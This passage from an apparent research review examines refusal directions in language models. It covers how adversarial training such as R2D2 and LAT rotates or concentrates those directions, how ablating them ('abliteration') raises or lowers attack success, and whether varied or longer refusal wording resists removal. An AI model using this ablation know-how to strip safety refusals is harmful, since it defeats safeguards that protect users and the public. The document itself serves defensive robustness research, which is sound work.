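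Lan and colleagues say that vectors from late layers could still separate harmful from safe prompts after step 100. Those vectors had become less usable under the selection rule. They did not ablate the step-100 vector at step 500, so their results do not show relocation, where an old vector fails and a new one works.

An earlier direction can also still cause refusal after a new one appears. In each of three models that Coalson and Hong trained in rounds, four to six of the directions from different rounds still made the final model refuse more than 20% of harmless prompts when added one at a time.

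The refusal signal in Mistral did not spread over more directions, at least by the measure the team used. They calculated an effective rank,

effective rank = exp(−sum of qᵢ log qᵢ)

where qᵢ is the share of the total squared size along the i-th singular direction. If one direction has 95% and another has 5%, the effective rank is 1.22. In both models it stayed between about 1.23 and 1.27 throughout training.

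This number is a poor measure of how refusal varies between prompts. Each row of the matrix is an average difference at one layer and token position, whereas the rows in the Llama 2 and OLMo studies come from individual prompts. The residual stream carries the same signal from layer to layer, so many rows will be similar. Hidden states also tend to grow in later layers, and Lan and colleagues did not rescale the rows, so the largest differences dominate the result. The ordinary model had almost the same effective rank without R2D2's refusal training, so it is hard to link the value to that training.

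### Rotation and robustness

If adversarial training works by turning the refusal direction, a model whose direction turns further should be more robust. Lan and colleagues tested this with principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines to subspaces. Two three-dimensional subspaces have three principal angles, and the largest is the angle between their least-aligned directions.

By step 500, the largest angle from the first checkpoint was 42.6° for R2D2 and 53.3° for ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning produced more rotation, but the fixed attacks succeeded on 57.8% of requests against that model and 25.0% against the R2D2 model. The team concludes that the amount of rotation doesn't explain robustness.

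The comparison favours that conclusion in two ways. First, the team measured the ordinary model from step 5 but the R2D2 model from step 30. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) found that refusal directions shift most early in ordinary fine-tuning, so the earlier starting point probably caught more of the shift. Second, the largest angle may come from an unimportant part of the subspace. The first singular direction accounted for at least 95% of the total squared size, leaving at most 5% for the second and third directions, which are easy to estimate badly.

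*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) compared 20 fine-tuned models with the models they came from. Among versions of one small Llama model, the cosine similarity between the old and new refusal directions ranged from 0.18 to 1.00. This similarity was only weakly associated with how much safety the models had lost, and some models whose refusal direction had barely changed still became much less safe.

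### Ablations that increase refusal

The team ablated either the chosen vector or a three-dimensional subspace computed from all five token positions at the same layer. At the late R2D2 checkpoints, removing the chosen vector made the model refuse more, the opposite of what we would expect if the vector carried refusal.

| Model and step | Ablation | Attack success | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
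| R2D2, 250 | None | 3.5% | 66.4% |
| | One vector | 0.3% | 76.4% |
| | Three directions | 0.0% | 98.8% |
| R2D2, 500 | None | 25.0% | 22.8% |
| | One vector | 0.3% | 36.4% |
| | Three directions | 0.0% | 96.8% |
| Ordinary, 500 | None | 57.8% | 7.6% |
| | One vector | 56.6% | 7.2% |
| | Three directions | 48.8% | 10.0% |

These effects are too large to be noise. Even the smaller change at step 500, from 22.8% to 36.4% of safe prompts refused, is about 3.4 standard errors. The attack rates after ablation are consistent only with a set of 320 attacks, while those without ablation are consistent with a set of 400, so the two sets may differ slightly. A slight difference between the sets could not explain a fall from 25.0% to 0.3%.

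The result shows that the late vectors affect refusal, but not that they carry it. Removing the subspace raised refusal of safe prompts from 22.8% to 96.8%, so if anything it was helping the model to answer, and "carrier" is a misleading name for it. The selection rule also has a weakness, because removing the single vector counted as a small change on the team's safe prompts but made the model refuse 14 percentage points more of the borderline ones.

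One possible cause is that ablation sets the component along the chosen direction to zero, and zero may not correspond to "no refusal". Suppose this component averages −4 for safe prompts and −1 for harmful ones. Ablation moves both to 0, which is further toward the harmful side than the average harmful prompt. The model would then treat every prompt as harmful.

*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) identified this problem and proposed setting the component to its average on harmless prompts instead of zero, as in the formula Yu and colleagues used. In one recurrent language model, ordinary ablation produced only nonsense, while the corrected version produced coherent text. Repeating the R2D2 ablations with this correction would be a simple test. If refusal then fell, setting the component to zero would explain why it had not fallen before.

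Another possibility is that ablation at layer 0 makes every prompt's representation unusual for the later layers. R2D2 trains a model to refuse prompts that contain odd strings of tokens, so the model might also refuse ordinary prompts that ablation has made odd in some other way. Consistent with this, the ordinary model, which had no such training, hardly refused more after ablation. Lan and colleagues don't report ablating random directions at the same layer, so it's unclear whether the chosen directions matter at all.

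At the step-50 checkpoint, by contrast, removing three directions broke the model. Refusal of safe prompts fell from 100% to 0%, but every reply to the ordinary requests was empty or nonsensical, and attack success stayed at 0%.

### Why repeated openings concentrate refusal

Lan and colleagues describe how a refusal signal changes but do not explain why it lies close to one direction. Labunets looks for the cause in the training data. Refusals in safety datasets often begin with the same word, and this repetition may push the hidden states of many prompts in the same direction.

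The argument starts with the last layer. Let h be the hidden state just before the reply. The model scores each possible next token k using a vector wₖ, and turns the scores into probabilities pₖ. If a training refusal begins with token r, the loss on that first token is −log pᵣ, and its gradient with respect to h is

(sum over all tokens of pₖwₖ) − wᵣ

Training moves h in the opposite direction, toward wᵣ. When every refusal starts with "I", wᵣ is the same for every prompt. If the first term also varies little between prompts, the gradients all point in nearly the same direction. If refusals started with four different words, training would instead move h toward one of four vectors, depending on the prompt.

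Labunets puts a number on this repetition. Build a matrix with one row per training example and one column per token in the vocabulary. Each row has a 1 in the column of the refusal's first token and 0 everywhere else. The squared singular values of this matrix are the numbers of times each first token appears, so

stable rank = (number of examples) ÷ (count of the most common first token) = 1 ÷ (largest token frequency)

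For 80 examples:

- One opening: 80 ÷ 80 = 1
- Four equally common openings: 80 ÷ 20 = 4
- Four openings, one of which begins 56 of the refusals: 80 ÷ 56 = 1.43

Adding new openings therefore has little effect if one remains dominant. R2D2 and CAT both train on a single fixed refusal, which gives a stable rank of 1, the lowest possible value.

The lemma is exact, but it describes only the training targets. The same pattern must still hold after the gradient is backpropagated to the middle layers, where researchers usually compute refusal vectors. Labunets proves that multiplying a matrix by an invertible map changes its stable rank by a factor of at most κ², where κ is the ratio of the map's largest singular value to its smallest. If κ is 1.1, a stable rank of 4 stays between 3.3 and 4.8. In a map fitted to real gradients in OLMo-2 1B, however, κ was about 15, so the bound allows the stable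 rank to change by a factor of more than 200. The proof also assumes that every prompt shares the same map, but in a transformer the map varies between prompts.

Labunets kept the weights of OLMo-2 1B fixed and computed gradients on 80 harmful prompts paired with refusals that had between 1 and 16 different openings. The stable rank of the gradients rose with the number of openings, both in the middle layers and in the last layer. In all nine settings, the stable rank at layer 7 was between 1.9 and 2.5 times that at layer 15, the last layer.

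Because training changes weights, a gradient on a hidden state only suggests where training would push it. Labunets therefore took one small training step on each prompt and measured how the hidden state moved. Steps on refusals moved hidden states toward the refusal direction, while steps on harmful answers or random English words moved them the opposite way. At layer 7, the main direction of movement had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal vector, so refusal openings seem to explain a good part of the vector, but not all.

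### Fine-tuning on varied openings

Labunets tested whether training on refusals with varied openings makes refusal harder to remove, using several copies of OLMo-2 1B trained to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. All copies saw the same questions, but each copy's training refusals had 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 equally common openings. For each copy, Labunets took the first checkpoint that refused at least 60% of the questions, computed a refusal vector at layer 8 and ablated it. Copies trained on more openings had a higher stable rank, especially in the middle and late layers, and ablation removed less of their refusal.

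This design is stronger than a comparison between existing models because the questions are the same and the checkpoints start from similar refusal rates, but the experiment is small. Labunets tracked two of the copies through training and found that ablation lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points with 8 openings and at most 37.5 points with 16. If these rates come from the 40 training questions, the gap is 7 questions, or about 1.6 standard errors. The trend over five copies is stronger evidence for the effect than the difference between any two of them.

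The tracking also showed that ablation worked best during a short period of training soon after the refusal rate peaked, and then became less effective. A model's vulnerability to ablation can therefore depend on when its training stopped. Most of the studies of adversarial training tested only the final checkpoint.

Comparing the released OLMo checkpoints gives some reason for caution about stable rank. The base model hardly refused and had no working refusal direction. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all of 60 harmful prompts, and its refusal vectors already had almost the same direction as the finished model's, with similar stable ranks. Yet ablation removed far less refusal from this checkpoint than from the later ones. Something other than the vectors' direction and stable rank must have made the later checkpoints easier to attack.

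Labunets considers only supervised fine-tuning and only the first token of each refusal, and tests each refusal vector on the same prompts used to compute it. None of the experiments includes an adversary. They show how the wording of refusals could affect concentration in an adversarially trained model, but not whether it did in the Llama 2 adapters.

### Longer refusals and reasoning

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, had already argued that short, uniform refusals make the refusal signal easy to remove. They fine-tuned three models on 5,711 ordinary requests and 4,289 harmful requests with longer refusals. Each refusal gave a neutral overview of the topic, then declined the request and explained why. The table shows how often each model refused 550 harmful questions after ablation of its own refusal vector.

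| Model | Original | Trained on longer refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.7% | 92.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 15.1% | 90.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% |

The figure for the original Llama 2 is close to the 20.4% that Abbas and colleagues found, although the two teams used different questions. The improvement is far larger than any that embedding training or LAT achieved in the same model. Incoherent replies rose to about 11% in Llama 2, and the judge may have counted some of them as refusals, but there were too few to explain an improvement this large.

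The result supports the idea that the form of a refusal matters, but it is weaker evidence that refusal had spread over more directions, because the team did not measure stable rank. A longer refusal starts like an ordinary answer, and the model refuses only after several sentences, so the hidden state just before the reply may contain little about refusing. A vector computed there could miss a signal that appears later. The team also did not train a model on the same requests with short refusals, which would show how much of the gain came from the extra training alone.

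In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B on safety data in three ways: with plain replies, with reasoning before the reply, and with pairs of good and bad replies. In all three models, the refusal directions from plain replies and from pairs were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the length of the refusal vector relative to the hidden states peaked in the middle-to-late layers after training on plain replies or pairs, but rose gradually through the network after training with reasoning.

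Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning. Labunets's account suggests that the cause may be simpler, since a reply that begins with reasoning doesn't begin with a refusal. The experiments by Nguyen and colleagues don't distinguish between these explanations, but they show that the refusal direction can change a great deal without any adversary. Comparisons of adversarial training methods therefore need to keep the form of the replies the same.

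### Stable ranks in the Llama 2 models

Labunets's hypothesis makes a prediction about the three Llama 2 models that Abbas and colleagues studied. Models with a higher stable rank should keep more refusal after ablation of their own vector. If the published shares come from a matrix without centring, the stable rank is the reciprocal of the first direction's share:

- LAT: 1 ÷ 0.54 = 1.85
- Original: 1 ÷ 0.4943 = 2.02
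- Embedding training: 1 ÷ 0.4376 = 2.29

Refusal rates after ablating each model's own vector follow the same order, at 17%, 20% and 38%. This matches the prediction, but three models are very weak evidence. If stable rank were unrelated to refusal, the two orders would still match one time in six. The difference in refusal between the LAT model and the original is also within the noise, so the only clear result to explain is the embedding-trained model's high refusal rate. That model would have the highest stable rank by chance one time in three.

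The match between stable rank and remaining refusal also depends on which vector the researchers ablate. When they ablate the original vector, the LAT model keeps the most refusal despite having the lowest stable rank, and the embedding-trained model loses most of its advantage. The orders would also no longer match if the researchers' earlier forum post gave the correct shares for the original and embedding-trained models, because those two models' stable ranks would swap places.

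A better test would train several Llama 2 adapters on the same harmful requests, half with one refusal opening and half with sixteen, and add adversarial latent perturbations to half of each group. If the wording of the refusals controls concentration, stable rank should change with the number of openings, with or without the perturbations. If latent training has its own effect, stable rank should also differ between adapters trained on the same refusals with and without perturbations.
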